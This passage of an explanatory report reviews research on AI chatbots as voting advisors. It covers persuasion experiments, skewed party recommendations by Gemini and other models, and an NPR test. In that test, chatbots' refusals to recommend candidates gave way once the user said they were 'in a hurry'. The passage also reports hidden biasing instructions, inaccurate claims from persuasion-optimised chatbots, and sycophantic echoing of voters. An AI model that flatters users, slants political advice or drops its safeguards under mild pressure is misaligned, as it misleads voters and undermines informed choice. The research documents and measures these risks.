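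Behaviour in Denmark also suggests that people accept much of what the tool gives them. Only 14% of users marked any issue as especially important, although doing so can change which party comes first. Even among those very interested in politics, the figure was 23%. Some users may have thought it fair to count every issue equally, and others may not have noticed the option.

These figures don't measure trust, because people also accept or check advice for other reasons. A user in a hurry may accept the standard weights of a tool she distrusts, and a curious user may read every explanation from a tool she trusts completely.

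The same problem affects surveys about trust in AI. Someone could tell a pollster that she would never let a chatbot choose her party, then ask one what each party plans to do about pensions and believe the answers. Another person might say he trusts chatbots but never ask them about politics. To find out whether trust predicts influence, researchers would have to ask people how much they trust AI before they receive advice, then compare how people with high and low trust respond to the same recommendation.

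Trust is also most useful when it responds to accuracy, because voters who treat every advisor the same will either miss good advice or have no protection from errors. Researchers could test whether trust responds this way by giving people advice of known quality and measuring whether they rely less on the worse advice.

### Does the voter or the ranking make people selective?

Much of this selectivity comes from the voters, who already have party loyalties and shortlists when they use a VAA. The division between unionists and nationalists long predates VAAs. Voters would probably resist a distant party whether a website or a chatbot suggested it.

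But a ranked list also makes it easier for users to be selective about the advice. The Danish results page showed the user's best match, followed by the five closest and the five most distant parties. A user could decide that her own party was close enough in third place, or take the second party if she disliked the first, without starting again. Users could also see how close the scores were and open any party's profile to check the match.

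A chatbot that names one party gives the user none of this unless she asks. A user who already supports a party can compare the answer with her own choice and reject it. Leaving out the alternatives may therefore affect undecided voters most, because they have no such choice to compare it with. In the European experiment, the jump in votes for parties shown in first place suggests that presentation can matter even when users see the whole list.

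Voters can also resist advice in a conversation in ways they can't with a list. A user can say that she would never vote for the recommended party and ask for another, or ask what the system has left out. Her objections may improve the advice, but they may also show the system which answer she wants. A system that tends to tell users what they want to hear might never give her unwelcome advice, and she would then look like a loyal voter whose choice the advice had confirmed.

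An experiment could test whether voters are selective about advice because of its format or because of their own loyalties. Researchers could ask everyone the same questions, score the answers the same way, and randomly show people either the full ranking or only the top party. If both groups rejected unwelcome advice equally often, their selectivity would come mainly from their loyalties. If people shown only the top party followed the advice more often, especially when the runner-up was almost tied, seeing the full ranking would have helped the others decide independently.

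## Does a conversation with an AI move voters more than a ranked list?

Judging by the experiments so far, a chatbot that argues for a candidate changes people's intended votes by about as much as a VAA does, even though chatbots can shift opinions on a single policy by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. But most of the chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade people, whereas a voter who asks an AI advisor which party suits her expects neutral help and may get a biased answer without realizing it.

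### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with an AI model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model. The model had instructions to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to each person's stated preferences, according to Vargiu and Nai in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Before and after the chat, people rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100.

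Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), where the conversation focused on the issue each person considered most important. The table compares people who talked with one candidate's chatbot with people who talked with the other's. For Canada and Poland, it covers only chatbots that were allowed to use facts and evidence.

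| Election and candidates | Gap on the preference scale | Gap in intended votes for the first candidate | Gap in intended votes for the second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Harris, Trump | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Canada: Carney, Poilievre | 10.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Poland, first round: Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 9.9 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Poland, run-off: Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | – | 11.4 | 13.3 |

These gaps are larger than the effect of either chatbot alone, because one moved people towards a candidate and the other moved them away. If the two effects were equal in size, each was half the gap. For intended votes, that is 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points in the US, 4.2 to 4.9 in Canada and 3.1 to 4.7 in the first round in Poland. The VAA in the 2024 UK experiment raised intended votes for the top-ranked party by 3.7 points immediately after people saw their result, which is within the range of the chatbots'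 effects. The comparison is rough because the countries, elections and participants differed.

However, the chatbots had a harder task. A VAA recommends a party that already shares many of the user's views, whereas each chatbot's candidate was assigned at random, so many people faced arguments against their own choice. In the US, the pro-Harris chatbot's effect on intended votes for Harris did not differ significantly between Harris supporters and Trump supporters.

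American voters had probably already heard most of the arguments about Harris and Trump, which may be why the US effects were the smallest. Lin and colleagues found much larger effects in Massachusetts, where they tested chatbots on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for a "yes" vote ended up 22.7 points more favourable to it than those who talked to one arguing for "no". Kalla and Broockman likewise found that human campaigners had more influence on ballot measures than on contests between parties.

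### Why a 3.9-point move is not 3.9% of the vote

The same average shift on a preference scale can change different numbers of votes. Suppose ten Trump voters each rate their preference for Harris at 10 out of 100, and a chatbot raises every rating to 14. The average has risen by four points, but all ten will still vote for Trump. In another group of ten Trump voters, nine don't move and one goes from 45 to 85. The average has again risen by four points, but one of the ten will now vote for Harris.

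The 3.9-point figure also covers only likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. Intended votes are a better measure for estimating election effects, but participants only reported how they would vote if the election were held that day. Such effects can fade before election day, as the VAA's did in the UK experiment.

Chatbots might also win votes by persuading supporters to turn out. In the US, Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.1 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump one, and the corresponding gap among Trump supporters was 2.2 points. In Canada, the chatbots had no significant overall effect on either candidate's supporters, and in Poland the overall effect was significant only among Trzaskowski's supporters. The VAA experiments that asked people after an election whether they had voted found no effect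 on turnout, so these stated intentions may not have led to more votes.

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the effect on candidate preference had lasted. To get this figure, they checked whether people who had moved furthest during the chat were still furthest from their starting point. This method can mistake a careless first answer for a lasting effect. Someone who usually rates Harris at 60 might click 50 in a hurry, then answer 60 after the chat and again a month later. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

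A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups is more reliable but less precise. It suggests that about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, but this was not distinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for her (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.5), while the two groups no longer differed in intended votes for Trump. The Harris result comes close to the kind of lasting change that would count against the minimal-effects argument, but several other results were not significant.

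### Which methods make a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested what makes chatbots persuasive. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

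The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user:

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best (open-source models) | +2.3 |
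| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of only to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed mainly in post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how an already trained model responds. This difference affected persuasiveness more than twice as much as the estimated gain from ten times as much computing power. A company could therefore make its chatbot more persuasive, deliberately or not, without building a larger model. Smaller organisations could do so too. The researchers raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, the same as the older GPT-4o, by having a second model choose among at least 12 draft replies.

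Personal information made little difference to persuasion, even when it included age, ideology and party. In Poland, Lin and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot was not significantly less persuasive on candidate preference when it did not personalise its arguments. Remembering personal details may therefore do little to make an AI advisor's arguments more persuasive, though those details could still change which party it recommends.

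Much of the chatbots' effect depended on facts. When Lin and colleagues told the Canadian chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the shift towards Carney fell from 4.6 points to 2.0, and the shift towards Poilievre from 5.2 to 2.5. In Poland, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no measurable overall effect without facts, and it pushed some of his own supporters towards Trzaskowski. Evidently, people were not deferring to the chatbot's choice of candidate merely because it came from an AI.

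People who talked with a chatbot had no easy way to check its facts. In *Levers*, fact-checks rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not, and the most persuasive methods tended to produce more errors. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of methods moved people by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had initially disagreed, and nearly 30% of the claims they read were inaccurate.

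The errors seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer could therefore make a chatbot accurate without making it less persuasive, as long as it still supplied plenty of information.

Vargiu and Nai report that most of the chatbots' claims in Lin and colleagues' experiments were accurate, but that claims supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less so in all three countries. An AI fact-checker gave 20 out of 100 to a pro-Trump passage about a Las Vegas mother whose son had used a school voucher. A pro-Harris passage about clean energy got 44, partly because it presented plans from her 2020 campaign as current. All the chatbots were told to be truthful, so the imbalance came from the models and not from a campaign that wanted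 to lie.

### Does the conversation itself matter?

None of these studies gave one group a VAA ranking and another a chat about the same parties, but several compared conversations with other one-way messages.

In *Levers*, some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to the model that wrote it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. The messages therefore moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10, so most of the effect did not depend on being able to reply.

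*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos in two experiments with a total of about 10,400 people, and also found no clear advantage. In the first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. In the second, chatbots did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

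The method Chen and colleagues chose may explain why their chatbots did no better than the videos. They told the chatbots to listen, show compassion and build rapport, as good doorstep canvassers do. In *Levers*, a similar approach was less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Chen and colleagues' chatbots also wrote only about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation.

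More recent chatbots provide far more material. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with human persuaders, including world-class competitive debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The models averaged 294 words per reply, or about 1,900 words over a typical conversation of six or seven turns. They shifted opinions on UK policies 4.6 points more than the debaters.

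The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared, even over debaters who had since trained against it. Conversations with the slower AI lasted almost as many turns, so the loss came from giving less information more slowly, not from shorter exchanges. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found a stronger effect than Chen and colleagues did, with seven newer models outperforming campaign advertisements.

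These results suggest that an AI advisor can give voters more to learn from and evaluate than a ranked list usually does, because a chatbot puts its reasons in the reply. A VAA also offers reasons, but users have to look for them, and few of the Danish users read the parties' explanations.

A conversation also gives a voter more to take on trust. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that the chatbot had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had read (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A voter persuaded by 20 claims she can't check hasn't fully deferred, because she has weighed reasons, but she has relied on the chatbot to supply them.

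Conversations may also have longer-lasting effects than a VAA result. In *Levers*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, while the UK VAA had lost about two thirds of its effect within two weeks. But when the 2026 team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Each of these figures comes from a single study or series of conversations, whereas someone who regularly uses an AI advisor could hear the same arguments many times.

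### A lean the user does not know about

Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain an issue has no such warning and may treat slanted answers as neutral information.

According to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats for their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The participants then used a version of ChatGPT to learn more and gave their opinions again. The researchers had biased some versions with hidden instructions, for example to respond as a "radical left U.S. Democrat", according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. People who talked to a biased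 version were more likely to shift their views.

The biased chatbots often swayed people by changing how they framed a topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025). Framing is hard for a user to detect because every sentence may be true. For example, when asked about a new housing law, one chatbot might begin with the families who need homes and another with the residents who will lose their parking. Each suggests what the law is mainly about without telling the user what to think.

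*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that framing alone could change decisions. The researchers asked 336 people whether to change US defence spending and gave them either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the subject in terms of particular values. They controlled the chatbots' content and avoided open partisanship and misinformation. People who used the value-framed chatbots still changed their budgets significantly more than those who used the neutral one.

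The conditions in both studies probably made people easier to influence. Fisher and colleagues picked topics on which few people had firm views, and the instruction to answer like a radical is much cruder than any political lean a mainstream developer would be likely to build in. Neither study measured votes, and someone who changes her mind about covenant marriage after five minutes may still vote for the party she has supported for 20 years.

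Chatbots can also lean politically without a hidden instruction. A study in *PNAS Nexus* examined summaries of historical events that popular chatbots wrote in answer to simple questions. The summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions even though nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade, according to Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, adds that this happened even when the information was accurate and the questions were neutral. The 2026 persuasion team also cites two studies, by Potter and colleagues and by Yousefi and Madsen, as evidence that ordinary conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views.

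This makes it hard to clearly distinguish a slanted chatbot from a helpful one. Even when a voter asks a neutral question and the developer intends a neutral answer, the selection of facts may favour one side. Participants in the Yale study read summaries rather than having conversations, so such a lean would presumably affect someone who asks only one question.

### Chatbots that help with a VAA

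One way to limit this influence is to let a chatbot explain the issues while a fixed formula does the matching, as in the VAAs with built-in chatbots described earlier. A user who doesn't understand a statement about mortgage tax relief can ask what it means before choosing "agree" or "disagree".

Experiments have found a drop in confusion, which should make the match more accurate, since an answer based on a misunderstanding can put the wrong party first. Conversational AI also increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet in a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2026), which Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

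The fixed formula doesn't guarantee neutral advice, however. Suppose the chatbot explains mortgage tax relief mainly as a cost to the treasury, and a user who would have clicked "agree" clicks "disagree" instead. The scoring is as fair as before, but her changed answer may put a different party first. The result would look exactly like one based on her own settled views.

VAA makers can at least reduce this risk, because they know which 30 or 38 statements people will ask about. They could write explanations in advance, have parties check them, and restrict the chatbot to that material. The argument summaries that Kamoen and Liebrecht tested need the same care, since someone has to choose the arguments and their order. An open-ended AI advisor answers questions nobody has seen beforehand, so its developer can test for slant only on a sample of possible questions.

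### Do paid participants exaggerate the effect?

Most participants in these experiments came from paid online panels, and they may have read the chatbots' messages more carefully than an ordinary voter would. In the UK VAA experiments, the advice had about half as much effect on ordinary users as on the paid panel.

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect measured in their survey would remain if the videos ran as real ads on YouTube. The median estimate was 14%, and estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. These are guesses about ads that interrupt what a person wants to watch. Someone who opens a chatbot to ask about the election is likely to pay more attention, so applying the same reduction to AI advice would probably understate its effect.

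The hardest part for a campaign is getting people to talk to its chatbot. When Chen and colleagues advertised one through Meta and offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement, but only 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages. The researchers also found that people they recruited this way seemed less willing to engage than panel members.

Payment does not seem to explain everything. In *Levers*, people could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The small effect that remained after several months in the 2026 study is also hard to explain if people had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

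An AI advisor doesn't have to recruit voters as a campaign does, because the voter starts the conversation. But she also decides how much to read. If she asks for a two-sentence answer, the advisor can't present 37 claims, and presenting many claims seems to be a large part of what makes AI persuasive. Experiments that require several long exchanges may therefore overstate the effect of quick questions but fairly represent the effect of a serious discussion.

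### Is a voter who asks for advice easier to move?

Several findings suggest that people who ask for advice are easier to influence than people assigned to a debate by researchers. Many people who ask have not yet chosen a party, and undecided voters responded most to the VAA in the UK experiment. In the 2026 persuasion study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue. Since the least informed voters have the most reason to ask for help, an AI advisor could most influence the people least able to spot its mistakes.

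Trust may also matter. Lin and colleagues found that in Canada, people who trusted AI more before the conversation moved further. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the idea that voters who choose to consult an AI are more receptive to it than a random sample would be. But the chatbots did not need to win people's trust to persuade them. In the US, trust in AI after the chat was about the same whichever candidate the chatbot had supported, and Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or an AI.

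On the other hand, many people who ask for advice only want to check a choice they have already made. They can also ask for the other side's arguments or tell the chatbot to stick to one topic, such as pensions, which most participants in a persuasion experiment have little reason to do. An advisor that answers them fairly gives reasons for and against each party, so some of its influence will cancel out within the conversation.

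Even a balanced conversation may leave some voters less sure of their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which could weaken their political attitudes but not strengthen them. A party supporter who becomes less certain is more like the undecided voters who respond most to advice, even if her vote doesn't change.

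Voters who ask a chatbot which party to choose are probably more open to influence than the people in the experiments, but a neutral advisor pushes them less than a chatbot told to campaign. The experiments cannot show which difference matters more, because they assigned people to a chatbot instead of studying voters who sought its advice.

The direction of the influence is easier to predict. VAAs move users towards many different parties, so much of their effect cancels out across the electorate, whereas the pro-Harris chatbot pushed all its users towards Harris. An AI advisor with a slight but consistent lean could therefore change fewer votes than a VAA but have a larger effect on who wins.

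## Which parties and candidates AI advisors recommend

In tests in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark, chatbots recommended a few parties far more often than expected from the test voters' policy positions. The favoured parties were not all on the same side of politics. In a test on American races, chatbots declined to name candidates at first, but after two or three prompts most listed candidates who suited the views the user had mentioned.

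### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza ran the most detailed test, using 6,022 people who said they had voted when they took part in a large academic survey after Germany's federal election of February 2025. Each had given a position from 1 to 11 on three issues (taxes versus social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth) and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these six numbers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, leaving out age, education and other personal details, and asked which party each person should vote for. They write that the advice rested on policy views and priorities alone, but they also list the party each person had voted for among the columns in the data prepared for Gemini, so it may have seen past votes.

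To judge the advice, the researchers took the parties' positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on similar scales. They scored each voter's congruence with each party as the negative of the weighted city-block distance described earlier, using the voter's importance ratings as weights. Full agreement scores 0, and each disagreement lowers the score. For example, a voter at 9 on immigration who rates the issue as very important (5) loses 5 points with a party at 10 and 15 points with a party at 6. The researchers' "expert model" recommends whichever of seven parties has the highest score.

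Gemini picked the same party as the expert model for just under 70% of respondents. Its advice would have raised congruence for just over half of respondents and lowered it for about 12%, compared with their actual votes. For just over a third, it recommended the party they had voted for. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to choosing a party about 1.6 points closer on an issue of the highest importance (7.84 ÷ 5). The predicted gain was 43% larger for people least interested in politics than for those most interested, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

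The test favours Gemini because the researchers scored it on the same three issues it had information about, while the voters had chosen on everything they cared about. Someone who voted for the Social Democrats (SPD) because of pensions would count as badly matched if the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) were closer to her on immigration. Atkinson and Saproza accept this and call the comparison an initial test.

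Gemini's recommendations were skewed compared with the expert model's. It recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with 19% or 20% for the expert model (the paper gives both figures). It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to about 2%, compared with 5% for the expert model, and hardly ever recommended BSW, which combines left-wing economics with restrictive views on immigration.

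Most of these departures stayed within the left or the right. The extra AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the expert model matched with the CDU/CSU or the liberal Free Democrats, and most people it matched with Die Linke were recommended the SPD instead. Voters may find such errors hard to spot. The Dutch study of Kieskompas users found that advice moved people only towards parties they were already seriously considering. A conservative will probably suspect a mistake if a chatbot recommends the Greens, but may not if it recommends the AfD, because they may already have been considering that party.

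Asking again would not remove Gemini's skew towards the AfD. When the researchers repeated the whole test, Gemini named a different party for 15% of respondents, or about 900 people, but each party's total barely changed because the random differences in individual answers cancelled out.

Atkinson and Saproza can't say where the lean comes from. They suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training text than its smaller rivals because it is controversial and gets heavy media coverage. Gemini may also have placed the parties differently than the experts did. If it rated the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration, for example, it would recommend the AfD to more opponents of immigration.

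A mismatch in the tax scale could also have affected the recommendations. In the survey, 11 means more social services, but the prompt told Gemini that 11 means lower taxes. The researchers write that they reversed the survey answers, but don't say whether they did so before uploading them. If they uploaded the original answers, Gemini would have treated supporters of a generous welfare state as supporters of tax cuts. That could explain some of the missing recommendations for Die Linke and BSW, and also an otherwise puzzling flow from the SPD to the CDU/CSU. The high overall agreement with the expert model makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the error would have affected only one of three issues.

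The set-up was also unlike a normal conversation. Gemini received the respondents in batches of 20 and filled in a party for each, so its answer for one person could have influenced its answer for the next. It gave no reasons, and respondents could not ask questions or add a fourth issue. Real users describe their views in words, often to a system that remembers earlier chats. The researchers tested only one model, and other models may favor different parties.

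### The same few parties in the Netherlands and Denmark

The Dutch data protection authority had found a stronger skew a year earlier. Before the October 2025 election, it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral with simulated voters whose views matched the positions of Dutch parties, according to Particle News. It compared the results with those of Kieskompas and StemWijzer.

In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' top recommendation was either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour. For one chatbot, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported more than 80%. If the simulated voters had been spread evenly over a dozen parties, any two parties together should have come first about one time in six.

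The chatbots gave about 30% of their recommendations to the PVV and 25% to GroenLinks-PvdA, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Because this split was fairly even, they did not push the whole electorate far to the left or right. They mostly took recommendations away from other parties on each side, including the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDA), which they almost never put first.

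They failed to do so even when a simulated voter's views exactly matched the CDA's. This is the authority's most damaging finding, because it doesn't depend on how closeness is measured. If a voter agrees with a party on everything, the distance between them is zero under both distance formulas described earlier, and the party gets the maximum score on StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat.

The authority blamed the way chatbots work and did not accuse anyone of deliberate bias. The Jakarta Post (2025) noted that the PVV was leading the polls at the time. As with the AfD, heavy coverage may have made chatbots likely to name the party whenever a voter sounded right-wing.

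Chatbots have less information to draw on in local elections. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth* reports that a second study by the authority, ahead of the 2026 municipal elections, found that chatbots often ignored local parties. Some VAAs that amateurs built with AI did worse. Local media reported that these tools asked about matters that councils do not decide and listed parties that did not exist, according to a 2026 briefing note from the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK), *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden*. The maker of one tool, keus.nl, took it offline and called it an interesting experiment with too many flaws.

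Models tested in Denmark favoured a different set of parties. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). They built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's VAA and asked the models to recommend parties. The models chose the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre first.

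Media coverage alone can't easily explain that result, because Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest and best-known parties. A simpler explanation that would fit all three countries is that chatbots sort voters roughly into left, right and perhaps centre, then tend to name the same party for everyone in a group. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, AI advisors would be least reliable in countries with many similar parties, where voters also turn to VAAs most often.

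### A model's opinions are a poor guide to its advice

Brandl and her colleagues also had the models give their own answers to the policy statements. The answers placed all of the models at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) likewise found a left-green tendency in every model it compared with the positions of German parties.

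AI advisors do not always send voters to the left. The Danish models over-recommended parties on both sides, and Gemini over-recommended the AfD, which is about as far from a left-green position as German parties get. Answering a policy question and matching a voter's answers to a party are different tasks, and a model can make mistakes in the second that are unrelated to its own policy answers. A developer could therefore make its model perfectly centrist on policy and still have an advisor that favours one party.

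The model's political leaning matters more when a voter asks about the issues themselves, because the answers may change her views before she is matched with a party or candidate.

### American candidates and refusals that give way

Several AI companies discourage their chatbots from recommending candidates. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR on how well that works. NPR posed as three voters and asked five chatbots about races in New York, including those for governor and attorney general. The voters were a liberal in Brooklyn who cared most about abortion rights, a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations, and an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living.

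All five declined at first, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the test. NPR got past most of the refusals by telling them that the user was "in a hurry". ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI then gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. Gemini refused all three voters. (On voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, a separate study in the same report found that 13.9% of chatbots' answers in October were outdated or wrong.)

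None of the five chatbots gave the independent voter a list of candidates. Abortion and guns divide American parties so clearly that mentioning either issue almost identifies a voter's party, whereas both parties promise to lower the cost of living. The chatbots therefore recommended candidates most readily to the voters who probably needed the least help. But the test included only one voter of each kind, so it can't show whether the issue or the word "independent" made the difference.

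OpenAI objected that NPR had tried to elicit a particular response and that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic replied that Claude had produced its lists in response to criteria in the prompts. It also said that in a sample from one week in September, about one in 10,000 US conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The sample predates the last weeks of the campaign, when more people would probably ask.

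A chatbot can also favour a candidate without recommending one, by giving more information about her than about her opponent. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, ChatGPT listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It had found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and wrote that it had avoided "assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence". This caution still left the voter with a fuller picture of Capito.

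The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, expects current tools to benefit more vocal candidates. Some campaigns now write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. A chatbot's lean toward a party or candidate can therefore come from outside the AI company, and it can change during a campaign, after researchers have finished testing.

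### Flattery, or giving voters their own views back

The West Virginia voter, Adam Johnson, called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". Researchers call this tendency to echo whatever views the user has signalled sycophancy. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that supports a voter's existing leanings. The voter would then leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

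Flattery is hard to measure in voting advice because a good advisor also has to respond to the user's views. If a voter says she wants stricter gun laws and the chatbot suggests a Democrat, it may have flattered her or matched her correctly. A cleaner test would keep her policy answers the same and change only a statement of party loyalty, such as "I usually vote Republican". If the recommendation changed, the chatbot would be responding to her loyalty rather than her policy views, though even that might not be flattery, because some voters might want their loyalty to count.

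In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner and colleagues told models "I am" or "You are", followed by the name of a German politician, and looked at how the models' answers to policy questions changed. "I am" describes the user, while "You are" asks the model to play a role. Flattery should shift the answers more with "I am", since only that prompt gives the model a user with known views to please.

Both versions shifted the answers by about the same amount. The researchers therefore think the models adapted to whichever politician the prompt mentioned, which is better described as personalization than sycophancy. The distinction may not matter much to a voter, because if she says she is a Green and gets Green answers, she has heard her own side again either way. The experiment dealt with policy answers and well-known politicians, so it does not show how often an ordinary voter's party loyalty would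 change the party a chatbot recommends.

American research also suggests that what users reveal can affect the answers. An MIT team asked about a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily from July to November 2024, and collected more than 16 million answers. Fortune (2025) described the chatbots as sensitive to steering. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, cites other work at MIT, whose researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

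### Why echoing and leaning have opposite effects

An advisor that echoes each voter and one that leans towards a party are both unreliable, but they affect an election differently. Suppose 500 supporters of party A and 500 supporters of party B ask for advice. In each group, 100 people are closer to the other party on policy.

An accurate advisor would tell those 200 people to switch, while one that only echoed each person's current choice would tell everybody to stay. A third advisor, which leans towards A, gives accurate advice to everyone closer to A but recommends A to one fifth of the people closer to B.

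| Advisor | B supporters advised to choose A | A supporters advised to choose B | Total advised to choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Echoes the user | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Leans towards A | 180 | 80 | 600 |

The echoing advisor doesn't change the parties' totals, so a study of the election result would not reveal the harm. But 200 people miss advice that could have helped them, and they may become more certain of a choice that suits them badly. If this happened over many elections, voters would become entrenched in their existing parties, and those parties would have less reason to fear losing them.

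The leaning advisor gives A an extra 100 recommendations. Each affected voter gets what looks like personal advice, and most of the recommendations are correct, so detecting the lean requires comparing the results for many users.

Real chatbots may both echo users' views and lean toward particular parties. Undecided voters give a chatbot less to echo than committed supporters do, so a lean can affect the advice they get more. They were also the ones who followed the VAA in the UK experiment. A chatbot could therefore reassure most partisans and still move undecided voters in one direction. NPR's test is a small piece of evidence against this in the US, since the independent got no candidates. In the Dutch and Danish tests, however, chatbots did give recommendations to simulated voters described by their policy views.

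The Dutch chatbots distinguished left-wing from right-wing voters, as an echoing advisor would, but recommended one party on each side to too many voters, so the pattern fits neither type exactly. This could change which party leads each side while barely changing the balance between left and right.

### What would neutral advice look like?

Whether an advisor has a directional bias, meaning that it recommends a party more or less often than a stated benchmark would for the same voters, depends on the benchmark. Equal shares for every party would be absurd, because some parties' positions are much more popular than others. The size of Gemini's lean towards the AfD varies with the alternative:

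- Just under 15% of the survey respondents said they had voted for the AfD, which makes Gemini's figure 14 points too high. Some AfD voters may have been unwilling to admit it.
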